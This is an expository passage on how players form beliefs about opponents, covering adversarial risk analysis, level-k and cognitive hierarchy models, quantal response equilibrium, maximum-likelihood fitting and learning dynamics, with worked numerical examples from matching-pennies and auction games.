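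Under Kadane and Larkey's argument, someone who has no evidence can rationally hold the 50 percent belief. Once Column has seen people play, he needs a way to revise it. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues describe a standard Bayesian rule that he could use. Column starts as if he had already seen a certain number of Top choices and a certain number of Bottom choices, adds the real ones, and uses Top's share of the total as his new belief.

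Suppose the Column player starts with a very weak opinion, equivalent to having seen each action once. After watching 24 of 25 Row players choose Top, he puts the probability of Top at 25/27, or about 93 percent. If he starts with the equivalent of 50 observations of each action, as someone with strong prior faith in the equilibrium might, he puts it at 74/125, or about 59 percent. He should choose Right in both cases, because Right is the better choice whenever the probability of Top is above one half. Both calculations assume that the next Row player resembles the 25 he watched and doesn't know his forecast.

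### What each side has to assume

Harsanyi's objection assumes that the players are rational and expect each other to be, which is a claim about particular people. It also assumes that this information narrows down what they should believe. That information does so completely in the service-quality game, but not at all in matching pennies, where all four actions are rationalizable. To get from rationality to a belief of 50 percent, Harsanyi needs a stronger assumption, such as his view that rational players with the same information will form the same beliefs.

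On Kadane and Larkey's view, if Column has good evidence that Row is rational and expects Column to be rational too, he should use it as he would any other evidence. But they deny that he must assume this before looking at the evidence.

Their own argument depends on the premise that no norm of rationality fixes a player's beliefs about the others. The advice to use all available evidence is itself a norm, but it leaves a player free to believe almost anything when there is little evidence. A Column player who feels sure, for no particular reason, that Row will choose Bottom is still maximising expected utility when he plays Left. An adviser facing a new auction format has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody has yet bid under the new rules. She needs a model that lets her apply evidence from other games, which makes it hard to dismiss Harsanyi's more modest suggestion that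 normative theory can help people form expectations.

Robert Nau tried to supply the missing norm in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992), where he supposes that the players learn each other's probabilities and utilities from the bets they accept. In the 320-cent game, choosing Top instead of Bottom gains Row 280 cents if Column plays Left and loses her 40 if he plays Right. If she chooses Top, she must think this gamble is worth taking, so she should also accept a small side bet that has payoffs in the same proportions and counts only if she plays Top. An observer can collect such bets from both players. Nau requires that the observer never be able to combine them into a riskless profit.

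This requirement extends the usual test of consistency for one person's probabilities to a group. Nau showed that it can reconcile a subjective view of probability with Harsanyi's equilibrium and its common prior, although the players' choices may then be correlated instead of independent. The requirement supplies a reason for the players' beliefs to fit together, as Harsanyi assumed, but only if the players are willing to disclose those beliefs through bets. Rival bidders and military opponents usually have good reasons to conceal what they think.

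### Advice to one player

Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, built a practical approach on the same idea. An adviser advises one party on how it should act, based on a description of how the other parties are likely to behave. People call this approach asymmetric because it holds only the client to a standard of rationality. The publicity argument doesn't apply to it, since the other parties never hear the advice.

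*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced a method for advising a decision-maker who faces intelligent opponents, with uses in counterterrorism, cybersecurity and auctions. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) contrasts the method with Harsanyi's treatment of games with private information. In adversarial risk analysis, the players' probabilities need not agree or be common knowledge, and the analyst solves one player's problem instead of looking for an equilibrium among all the players.

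Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, illustrate the uncertainties a bidder faces with Daphne and Apollo, who submit sealed bids for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. If Daphne has not inspected the book, its condition is a matter of chance. She also does not know what it is worth to Apollo or how much money he has. Finally, she does not know how he will decide on a bid, and Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty. He might look for an equilibrium, or he might simply offer some fraction of what the book is worth to him. Ordinary equilibrium analysis excludes concept uncertainty by assuming that Apollo is looking for an equilibrium.

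The analyst turns these uncertainties into a forecast by simulation. She draws a possible opponent from her beliefs about what he wants and expects, works out what that opponent would do, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated opponents who choose an action becomes her probability that the real opponent will choose it.

Ríos Insua and colleagues apply the method to a defender who decides whether to protect a target before an attacker decides whether to strike. The attacker values a successful attack at 1, a failed attack at 0 and not attacking at *u*, so he attacks if he thinks his chance of success is greater than *u*. The defender does not know *u* but thinks low values are more likely than high ones, so she assigns a probability of 1 − (1 − *x*)² to *u* being below any number *x* between 0 and 1. She thinks the attacker would put his chance of success somewhere between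 0.5 and 1 against an unprotected target and between 0.1 and 0.4 against a protected one, with all values in each range equally likely. Averaging over those ranges gives a 92 percent probability of attack without protection and 43 percent with it. The defender can then judge whether this reduction justifies the resources that protection requires.

The attacker in this example is himself a perfect maximiser of expected utility, so the model of the opponent is still derived from rationality. Its inputs are uncertain and come from an expert's judgement, not from records of attacks. Kadane and Larkey's argument permits this, but it is very different from using 25 observed choices. The method does allow other kinds of opponent. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) considers adversaries who follow different kinds of rationality, including some who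 behave at random.

Ríos Insua and colleagues' simulated comparison doesn't support their claim that breaking the forecast into smaller questions makes it more precise than asking an expert for the probability of attack directly. Direct answers have a variance of about 0.056 in the comparison, and the decomposed forecasts only about 0.00002. In the version that produced these numbers, the assumed distributions imply a probability of attack of exactly 2/3 for the unprotected target. Each forecast used 10,000 random draws, and the variance of such an estimate is (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or about 0.00002. The smaller variance is therefore the noise in the simulation, which more draws would reduce further. It doesn't measure whether experts would agree on the inputs or whether attackers would behave as forecast. Their argument that experts find the smaller questions easier is more plausible, and they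 cite empirical tests of decomposition in other kinds of forecasting.

### When the opponent is modelling the adviser's client

Myerson raised the main objection to this approach in 1991, in a passage quoted in Wang's *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2011). To forecast Row's choice, Column tries to imagine himself in her position. But Row cannot choose until she has a forecast of Column, so he cannot predict her until he knows what an intelligent person would expect him to do, which is the problem he started with. Myerson concluded that Column would have to give up this attempt and solve both players' problems together, as game theory does.

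In matching pennies, this can lead to serious mistakes. Column should play Right if he expects Row to play Top for the big prize, but Left if he expects her to foresee that and switch to Bottom. Each further step of reasoning reverses the advice, so his choice depends entirely on where he stops.

One reply is to model only as many levels of reasoning as people use. Wang compares the approach to a Bayesian version of level-k thinking, in which a level-0 player does not reason about others and each higher level responds to the level below. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. In their auction, Daphne supposes that Apollo does not expect her to reason about him. Apollo puts his chance of winning with a bid of *a* dollars at (*a*/200)⁹. If the book is worth *A* to him, he maximises his expected profit, (*A* −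 *a*)(*a*/200)⁹, by bidding 0.9*A*.

Daphne does not know *A*, but she thinks it lies between $140 and $200, most likely near $170. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. She values the book at $175, so she chooses the bid *x* that maximises 175 − *x* times her chance of winning. Banks and colleagues give this bid as $161.67, but with the triangular distribution they specify, the best bid is about $156. It wins 61 percent of the time and yields an expected profit of $11.50, compared with $10.26 for a bid of $161.67.

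Each further step of reasoning that Daphne attributes to Apollo gives her more to estimate. If Apollo bids by habit, she needs only a record of his bids or an expert's opinion of them. If he responds to a forecast of her bid, she needs to estimate his valuation and his forecast. If he thinks she is forecasting his bid too, she must also estimate what he believes about her valuation and about her beliefs about him. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* presents the method as relatively easy because it solves only one player's problem, but Banks and colleagues admit that the mathematics can become as complex as game theory's.

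Another reply, known as mirroring, follows the regress until it reaches a stable answer. In Wang's example, a convoy commander chooses a route through a road network while insurgents choose where to plant bombs. She starts with one guess about where the bombs will be and another about which routes the insurgents expect her to take. She simulates many possible insurgents, works out the best bomb placement for each, and uses the results to revise her guess about the bombs. She revises her guess about the insurgents' expectations by working through her own problem as they would see it. She repeats both steps until the two guesses are consistent, then chooses her route using her own knowledge of how bad each loss would be for her.

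Mirroring stays close to Myerson's position, because the commander still looks for an equilibrium, although she builds it from her own beliefs. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that for a two-person auction it gives the same answer as Harsanyi's theory. With a third bidder the answers can differ, because Daphne may expect Bob to bid high while thinking that Apollo expects Bob to bid low. In matching pennies, where both players know all the payoffs, consistent guesses would bring Column back to a forecast of 50 percent for Top. Mirroring would therefore have failed against the Virginia students for the same reason equilibrium did. Recent work still tends to begin with simpler opponents. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) studies a convoy whose adversary knows all the payoffs and costs, and leaves mirroring for cases in which the adversary also has to learn.

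The most convincing reply is that Column can predict Row's choice without imagining himself in her position. If he has watched 25 people in that position, he can forecast the next one without knowing how any of them reasoned. Myerson's regress begins only when he tries to work out her choice from her reasoning. Every analysis has to take something as given, as Nau (2011) observes in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* about a related regress over how much of their beliefs players choose to reveal. Equilibrium theory takes as given that beliefs and behaviour match, while Column can take as given what he has observed.

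The objection still holds when Row may have seen the same data. Banks, in the talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, suggests assigning probabilities to several kinds of opponent and responding to the mixture. Suppose Column thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Row will behave like the students, a 20 percent chance that she will play the equilibrium, and a 20 percent chance that she has anticipated him and will play Bottom. The probability of Top is then 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.676, so Right has an expected payoff of about 67 cents and Left about 53. If Row can only behave like the students or have anticipated him, Column should switch to Left only if he thinks the chance that she has anticipated him is above 48 percent.

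## How models of limited reasoning are built and fitted to human play

Column's record of 25 Row players is a good guide to the next player's choice only while the payoffs stay the same. After watching the 320-cent game, he would estimate about a 96 percent chance that the next player chooses Top. If Row's prize then fell to 44 cents, his estimate would be far too high, because only 8 percent of Goeree and Holt's students chose Top in that version. To use evidence from one game in another, he needs a model that connects choices to payoffs.

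Behavioural game theorists build models of limited reasoning by starting from the normative theory and dropping only the parts that experiments contradict. The chapter *Cognitive Hierarchy* lists three principles of ordinary game theory: players think strategically, they choose best responses, and their beliefs are mutually consistent, meaning each player's beliefs match what the others do. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop mutual consistency. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) keeps it and instead lets players make errors. Researchers then estimate the model's free parameters, usually one to five, from data.

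### Steps of reasoning in the guessing game

The idea that people reason in a small number of steps owes much to an experiment in Nagel (1995), *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each person in a group of 15 to 18 chose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13, and the others won nothing.

The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Repeated deletion leads to the equilibrium, as it did in the service-quality game. Two thirds of the average can never be more than 66.7, so the first step removes every larger number, and the second removes everything above 44.4. A player who reasons less thoroughly might suppose that the others pick at random and average about 50, and so choose 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 would choose 22, and one who expects them to choose 22 would choose 15.

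The 67 people who played this version had an average first guess of 36.73. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. Almost half of the guesses were between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, the ranges around one and two steps of reasoning respectively, and at most a tenth of the players went three or more steps. The best choice was about 25, so a player who chose the equilibrium would have been far from the winning number.

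Nagel also changed the multiplier. With one half, the first two steps are 25 and 12.5, and the average guess fell to 27. With four thirds, the steps are 67 and 89, and the average rose to 60. People who picked at random, or who always chose a favourite number, would not have changed their guesses with the multiplier. The location of the clusters also suggests that most players were not deleting bad choices from the top, because when the multiplier is two thirds that procedure passes through 67 and 44 instead of 33 and 22.

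### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson found similar steps in games with a few actions, and Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta developed the level-k model further in 2001. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, state a version with three levels. A level-0 player chooses each of *m* actions with probability 1/*m*. For level 1 and level 2, let *B*ₖ be the set of best responses to level *k* − 1. A level-k player then chooses action *a* with probability

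- (1 − εₖ)/|*B*ₖ| if *a* is in *B*ₖ
- εₖ/(*m* − |*B*ₖ|) if it is not,

where |*B*ₖ| is the number of actions in the set and εₖ is the chance of an error. Players ignore the errors of the level below when they form their beliefs. The forecast for the whole population is the average over levels, weighted by the share αₖ of players at each level. The model has four parameters to fit: two shares, since the three must add up to 1, and two error rates.

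In the 320-cent game, a level-1 Row player expects Column to choose Left half the time. Top is then worth 180 cents on average and Bottom 60, so she chooses Top. A level-1 Column player expects Row to choose Top half the time and is indifferent between Left and Right. At level 2, Column expects Top and chooses Right, while Row still expects an even split and stays with Top. A level-3 Row player would expect Right and switch to Bottom. The model therefore explains the students' choices only if few of them reasoned as far as level 3.

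The level-3 player's belief is rather strange, since she is sure that every Column player is at exactly level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, give players a broader view of the population. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of players who take *h* steps, a player who takes *k* steps believes that the share is

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)] for *h* below *k*, and zero otherwise.

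In this model, each player knows the relative numbers of people who take fewer steps of reasoning than she does, but wrongly believes that nobody takes as many or more. Camerer and colleagues justify this mistaken belief with psychological evidence that people overestimate their relative skill. Players who take at least one step choose an exact best response to their beliefs.

To avoid estimating every share separately, Camerer and colleagues reason that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so the ratio of *f*(*k*) to *f*(*k* − 1) should shrink as *k* grows. If the ratio is τ/*k*, the shares follow a Poisson distribution,

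*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ)τ^*k* / *k*!,

and the only parameter is τ, the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two, 13 percent take three and 7 percent take more.

In the guessing game, a two-step player with τ = 1.5 thinks that 40 percent of the others average 50 and that 60 percent choose 33. She expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27, whereas a level-2 player would guess 22. The difference is larger in the 320-cent game. A three-step Row player believes that 34 percent of Column players choose Left, because she thinks most of them take fewer than two steps. Top is the better choice whenever more than 12.5 percent choose Left, so she chooses Top, as does every Row player who takes more steps. The model predicts that 89 percent of Row players choose Top and 28 percent of Column players choose Left.

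Cognitive hierarchy also gives a single forecast in games with several equilibria. In Hillas and Kohlberg's stag hunt, a one-step player expects the other hunter to hunt the stag half the time, so on average the stag is worth 4.5 to her and the hare 7.5. She chooses the hare, and so does everyone who takes more steps. The forecast can also depend on the size of the group. Suppose the stag is worth 1 if everyone hunts it and 0 otherwise, while the hare is always worth 0.4. With two hunters, a one-step player thinks the stag hunt has a one-in-two chance of success and joins it. With three, she thinks the chance is one in four and hunts the hare. Camerer and colleagues point out that larger groups end up at the worse equilibrium more often in experiments.

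Their other main example is a game that people play surprisingly close to equilibrium. Many firms decide at once whether to enter a market that has room for a fraction *d* of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 if there isn't, and staying out pays 0.5. Suppose *d* is 0.4 and τ is 1.5:

- Half of the zero-step players enter.
- One-step players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out.
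- Two-step players expect only 20 percent to enter, so they go in.
- Three-step players expect 45 percent and stay out.
- Four-step players expect 39 percent and go in.
- Everyone who takes more steps stays out.

Overall, 41 percent of players enter, almost exactly the equilibrium number, although nobody in the model looks for an equilibrium. Players who take more steps of reasoning enter when they expect the others to leave room. Daniel Kahneman, who ran early experiments of this kind, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." The model also reproduces a common departure from equilibrium, in which too many players enter small markets. At *d* = 0.3, it predicts that 36 percent will enter.

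### Noisy choice and quantal response equilibrium

Cognitive hierarchy treats all mistakes alike. The only players who ever choose a worse action are those who take no steps, and they do so as readily when it costs a dollar as when it costs a cent. Quantal response makes costly mistakes rarer. In its usual form, the logit, a player whose action *a* has expected payoff *u*(*a*) chooses it with probability

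*P*(*a*) = e^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ e^(λ*u*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions *b*. Evans and Prokopenko derived this formula from a cost of thinking. With only two actions, it reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)), where Δ is the amount by which the first action's expected payoff exceeds the second's. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, mention another interpretation, in which players choose perfectly but also care about something that the researcher cannot see. The forecasts are the same either way.

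The formula needs a belief about the other player before it can produce a forecast. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, supplied one by requiring every player's belief to match the others' actual, noisy behaviour. In the 320-cent game, let *p* be the probability of Top and *q* the probability of Left. Top is worth 320*q* − 40 cents more than Bottom to Row, and Right is worth 80*p* − 40 cents more than Left to Column. A QRE is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both of these equations:

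- *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(320*q* − 40)))
- *q* = 1/(1 + e^(λ(80*p* − 40)))

When λ is 0.05 for each cent of payoff, the solution has Row playing Top with probability *p* = 0.818 and Column playing Left with probability *q* = 0.219. These probabilities are consistent with each other. If Row plays Top 81.8 percent of the time, Right is worth 25.4 cents more to Column than Left, so Column plays Left with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.27)), or about 22 percent. If Column plays Left 21.9 percent of the time, Top is worth 30 cents more to Row than Bottom, so Row plays Top with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82 percent.

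QRE therefore predicts the own-payoff effect, which the Nash equilibrium does not. Row plays Top more than half the time only if Top has the higher expected payoff, which requires Column to choose Left more than one time in eight. As λ increases, Row needs a smaller payoff advantage to play Top at a given rate, and the prediction moves towards the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0.2, the prediction is 62 percent Top and 13 percent Left. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish and, except in special cases, selects a single one.

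In this game, the highest probability that logit QRE can give Top is about 85 percent, near λ = 0.03. The students' 96 percent is above that limit but does not rule the model out. If each of 25 people had an 85 percent chance of choosing Top, 24 or more would choose it about 9 percent of the time. The limit comes from the logit formula and from treating cents as payoffs. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* begins with a broader family of response curves that satisfy four axioms. The choice of family matters because QRE can fit any behaviour in any game when the modeller has enough freedom over the errors, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

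### Combining steps and noise

A model can also let players reason in steps and make errors that depend on cost. Stahl and Wilson proposed such a model in 1994, and Wright and Leyton-Brown call it quantal level-k. If QR(*s*; λ) stands for the logit response to a belief *s*, the levels are:

- level 0: 1/*m* for each action
- level 1: QR(level 0; λ₁)
- level 2: QR(*s*₁; λ₂), where *s*₁ = QR(level 0; λ₁₍₂₎) is what level-2 players think level-1 players do

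Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors but can misjudge how many, so λ₁₍₂₎ may differ from λ₁. Including the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, the model has five parameters.

Suppose all three precision parameters are 0.025 for each cent of payoff. A level-1 Row player sees a 120-cent advantage in Top and chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 95 percent. A level-2 Column player who expects this thinks Right is worth 36 cents more than Left, and chooses Left with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.905)), or 29 percent. A level-1 Column player would still choose Left half the time. Level-2 Row players also choose Top 95 percent of the time, so a population made up entirely of level-2 players would produce both the 95 percent for Top and the 29 percent for Left.

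| 320-cent game | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96% | 16% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| QRE, λ = 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal level-k, all players at level 2, λ = 0.025 | 95% | 29% |

All three behavioural models predict the Row players' choices much more closely than the Nash equilibrium does, but they overestimate how often Column chooses Left. The values of λ in the table are only illustrative, and Camerer and colleagues suggested the value of τ as a rule of thumb for many games.

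Adding noise to the cognitive hierarchy gives the quantal cognitive hierarchy. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, define it with one precision parameter for everyone. A level-k player makes a logit response to the mixture of all lower levels, and the forecast averages over levels:

*P*(*a*) = Σ *f*(*k*) *s*ₖ(*a*), where *s*ₖ = QR(mixture of levels 0 to *k* − 1; λ).

If *f* is Poisson, only τ and λ need fitting.

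Rogers and colleagues connected the two families by starting with QRE, letting players differ in λ, and assuming that each player underestimates how precise the others are. This model becomes the cognitive hierarchy if every player who responds to payoffs at all does so perfectly. A modeller can therefore move between QRE and the cognitive hierarchy by changing how much players differ and how well they understand those differences.

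### Fitting the parameters by maximum likelihood

Researchers usually estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose all 25 Row players in the 320-cent game were level-1 players with the same λ. Each would then choose Top with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−120λ)). If they chose independently, the probability of the observed sequence of 24 Tops and one Bottom is the product of the individual probabilities, *P*²⁴(1 − *P*), which is called the likelihood of λ. Because a product of many probabilities is very small, researchers work with its logarithm, 24 log *P* + log(1 − *P*), which peaks at the same λ.

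| λ (per cent of payoff) | Probability of Top | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 77% | −7.8 |
| 0.0265 | 96% | −4.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | −6.1 |

A λ that is too low makes the 24 Tops unlikely, and one that is too high makes the single Bottom almost impossible. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to *P* to zero gives 24/*P* = 1/(1 − *P*), so *P* = 24/25 and λ = log(24)/120, or about 0.0265.

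To fit a model to several games, the researcher multiplies their likelihoods together and looks for the single set of parameters that maximizes the product. This assumes that the observations are independent and that the same true parameters apply to every game, as Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012) state in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*. They first converted all payoffs to cents, because λ depends on the units. For a single parameter such as τ, they tried every value from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01. For models with more parameters, they used an algorithm that moves towards higher likelihood, and started it from 500 random points because it can get stuck at a local maximum.

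If a model gives probability zero to even one observed choice, the likelihood of the whole data set is zero. This is a frequent problem for Nash equilibrium. In 82 percent of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown collected, at least one person took an action that had probability zero in every equilibrium. Cognitive hierarchy avoids the problem because its zero-step players, a share *f*(0) of the population, choose uniformly at random, which gives each of *m* actions a probability of at least *f*(0)/*m*.

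Maximum likelihood can also be used to rank models. Fitted to all 50 choices in the 320-cent game, the model with τ predicts 95 percent Top and 15 percent Left at its best value, about 2.4. QRE predicts 83 and 24 percent at its best λ, about 0.0425. Each model has one fitted parameter, but the observed choices are about 12 times as probable under the τ model as under QRE. With the same τ, the model also predicts play well in the other two versions. For the 44-cent prize, it predicts 5 percent Top and 85 percent Left, and Goeree and Holt observed 8 and 80 percent. For the symmetric game, it predicts an even split for both players, and they observed 48 percent Top and 48 percent Left. This is an easy test because the 44-cent version is close to a mirror image of the 320-cent one, but the fitted model does adjust to the new prize, which a count of past choices cannot do.

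The best-fitting value of τ varies with the players and the game. Camerer and colleagues estimated it for 24 sets of guessing-game data by matching the model's predicted average guess to the actual average. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, although the paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median. They are close to zero for students at a community college, 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 about doubled the estimate, which fits a theory in which people weigh the effort of thinking against the reward, but only 14 people played for the higher stakes.

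Camerer and colleagues concluded that a τ of 1.5 would work for many new games. Wright and Leyton-Brown used combined data from nine experiments and found a more than 99 percent probability that τ was between 0.51 and 0.59. This difference affects the model's predictions. With a τ of 0.55, it predicts only 71 percent Top and 45 percent Left in the 320-cent game.

Each model therefore combines something that its authors kept from the normative theory, something that they assumed, and something that they fitted.

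| Model | Kept from the normative theory | Assumed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | Beliefs match behaviour | Logit errors, the same λ for everyone | λ |
| Level-k | Best response to a belief, apart from errors | Uniform level 0, others exactly one level lower, no level above 2 | Shares of levels, error rates |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | Exact best response to a belief | Uniform level 0, Poisson shares, nobody else thinks as far | τ |
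| Quantal level-k | Better actions more likely, given a belief | Uniform level 0, logit errors, no level above 2 | Shares of levels, three values of λ |

The logit formula is an assumption because its derivation depends on a particular measure of mental effort. The Poisson distribution can be partly derived from limits on working memory, but those limits do not imply that the share of players who reason *k* steps is exactly τ/*k* times the share who reason *k*−1 steps. Camerer and colleagues also had an empirical reason to use the distribution, since estimating the shares freely improved the log-likelihood by less than 1 percent in four of the five data sets they examined.

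### Why level 0 matters

All the step models depend on what level-0 players do, because every higher level responds to it directly or indirectly. Camerer and colleagues call uniform random choice by level-0 players "a placeholder assumption", and a different assumption can change both the fitted parameters and what they seem to mean.

Suppose a researcher assumes that level-0 Column players choose Left 30 percent of the time rather than 50. Top is then worth only 56 cents more than Bottom to a level-1 Row player, down from 120. To reproduce the observed 96 percent, λ must be log(24)/56, or 0.057, more than twice the earlier estimate. Both versions fit the Row players' choices perfectly. The data determine only the product of λ and the payoff difference, so reading λ as a measure of how carefully people choose also relies on a guess about level 0.

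The assumption about level 0 also affects how deeply people appear to reason. A plausible alternative to random choice is the maxmax rule, under which a player takes the action with the largest possible payoff. A level-0 Row player would then choose Top for the 320 cents. A level-1 Column player who expects this, with λ = 0.025, chooses Left 27 percent of the time. With a uniform level 0, Column reaches a similar figure, 29 percent, only at level 2. A researcher who saw only Column's choices could not tell whether Column was reasoning one step from a maxmax level 0 or two steps from a uniform one.

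d'Eon and colleagues found a more extreme case of this problem in GameNet, a neural network that learns level-0 behaviour from data and then adds levels of reasoning on top. GameNet's developers had noticed that it predicted best when they treated every player as level 0, which might suggest that people do not reason about each other at all. But d'Eon and colleagues proved that the part of the network meant for level 0 could compute a quantal response to an opponent who follows maxmax. It could therefore reason about opponents while carrying the label of a player who doesn't.

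Their replacement, ElementaryNet, first combines the two players' payoffs at each outcome into a single number. The network can use several such combinations, such as the sum of the payoffs or the difference between them, but must process each one separately. They proved that this prevents level 0 from using the opponent's payoffs to forecast the opponent's choice and then using its own payoffs to respond. Under this restriction, removing the higher levels made the predictions significantly worse, so the steps of reasoning added something that level 0 could not provide alone.

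Researchers can also constrain the level-0 assumption by measuring level-0 behaviour separately. In hide-and-seek, one player chooses a labelled place to hide and the other chooses where to look. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained the results in 2007 with a level 0 based on salience, or how much each label stands out. Wolff (2017) measured salience in four experiments and put the results into their model, but none of the four measures allowed it to explain behaviour. A modified version, in which players follow salience when payoffs are equal, fitted hide-and-seek well but failed in a game where players try to avoid matching each other. A level 0 that fits one game may therefore describe only that game, and measuring it independently is a good way to check.

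### Learning over repeated rounds

These models describe a first encounter. When people play again they can also learn, and Camerer and Ho (2015), in *Behavioral Game Theory Experiments and Modeling*, distinguish learning from the payoffs that players received from learning from the payoffs that they gave up by choosing something else. Their experience-weighted attraction model, published in 1999, allows for both. Each action *j* has an attraction *A*ⱼ, a running score of how good it seems, and *N* records how much experience the scores contain. After round *t*, the player updates them as follows:

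- *N*(*t*) = ρ*N*(*t* − 1) + 1
- *A*ⱼ(*t*) = [φ*N*(*t* − 1)*A*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *w*ⱼπⱼ(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

Here πⱼ(*t*) is the payoff action *j* would have given against the opponent's actual choice. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. The parameter φ sets how quickly old attractions fade, and ρ sets how quickly the weight of past experience fades. The player then makes a logit choice with attractions in place of expected payoffs.

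Suppose a Row player begins the 320-cent game with the level-1 values of 180 for Top and 60 for Bottom, and with *N* = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.025. She chooses Top and Column chooses Right, so she receives 40 cents and misses the 80 that Bottom would have paid. Her new score for Top is (0.9 × 180 + 40)/1.9 = 106. If she ignores the missed payoff (δ = 0), her score for Bottom is 28, and she chooses Top next time with probability 88 percent. The probability is 81 percent if she gives the missed payoff half weight (δ = 0.5) and 71 percent if she gives it full weight (δ = 1). All three are below the initial 95 percent, consistent with the shrinking own-payoff effect in Goeree and Holt's ten-round version.

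With δ = 1 and φ = ρ = 1, each score is the action's expected payoff given a belief formed by counting the opponent's past choices. This is the Bayesian rule that Column used to revise his forecast of Row, with a noisy response added, and it can be derived from rational belief. Setting δ to 0 gives a form of reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have given them high payoffs. Values in between have no such derivation, and researchers fit δ, φ, ρ and λ to the sequence of choices. They can also fit the starting scores or take them from a model of first-round play, such as the one-parameter model that *Cognitive Hierarchy* proposes for this purpose.

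The later rounds of the guessing game are strong evidence that missed payoffs affect learning. Nearly everyone wins nothing in any given round, so players who learned only from what they received would have almost nothing to learn from. Yet in the two-thirds version, the four groups' median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found that players tended to adjust their guesses towards what would have done better in the previous round. They did not generally reason more deeply with experience. Two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average remained the most common depth, and guesses fell because that average kept falling.

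## Deriving an agent's behaviour from how it learns

The learning rule of a pricing program or a bidding tool is written in its code. A modeller who knows the rule, or can reasonably assume what kind it is, can derive the agent's behaviour from it without assuming that the agent is rational and without fitting a response curve to its past choices. Researchers who model human learning have to fit the model's parameters because they cannot see how a person learns.

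### Regret and ordinary matching pennies

Much of this work assumes that agents learn well enough to have little regret. A player's regret is what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds so far, minus what the player actually earned. Suppose Column shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds of ordinary matching pennies. Row would have gained 20 pennies by always showing heads. If she actually gained 5, her regret is 15 pennies, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret learner's average regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponents do. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras consider this a minimal assumption in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), since the players need not know the rules or even that they are in a game.

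The most common way to achieve no regret is to add up what each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with the highest totals, with a penalty on extreme strategies. One penalty gives the logit formula, with total past payoffs in place of expected payoffs. Another gives gradient descent, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

Suppose each player in matching pennies keeps a score for heads. While the score is between 0 and 1, it is the player's probability of showing heads. The player always shows heads if the score is above 1 and always shows tails if it is below 0. After each round, each player adds to their score 0.15 times the expected payoff of heads against the other's current probabilities. If Row starts with a 60 percent chance of showing heads and Column with a 50 percent chance, their probabilities change as follows.

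| Updates | Row's chance of heads | Column's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 11 | 34% | 51% |
| 22 | 76% | 47% |
| 33 | 9% | 58% |
| 38 | 54% | 100% |

Row moves towards whatever Column has been showing, and Column moves away from whatever Row has been showing, so their strategies circle the equilibrium in widening loops. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved that this continues for only a finite number of rounds, and that in every round after that, at least one player shows one side with certainty.

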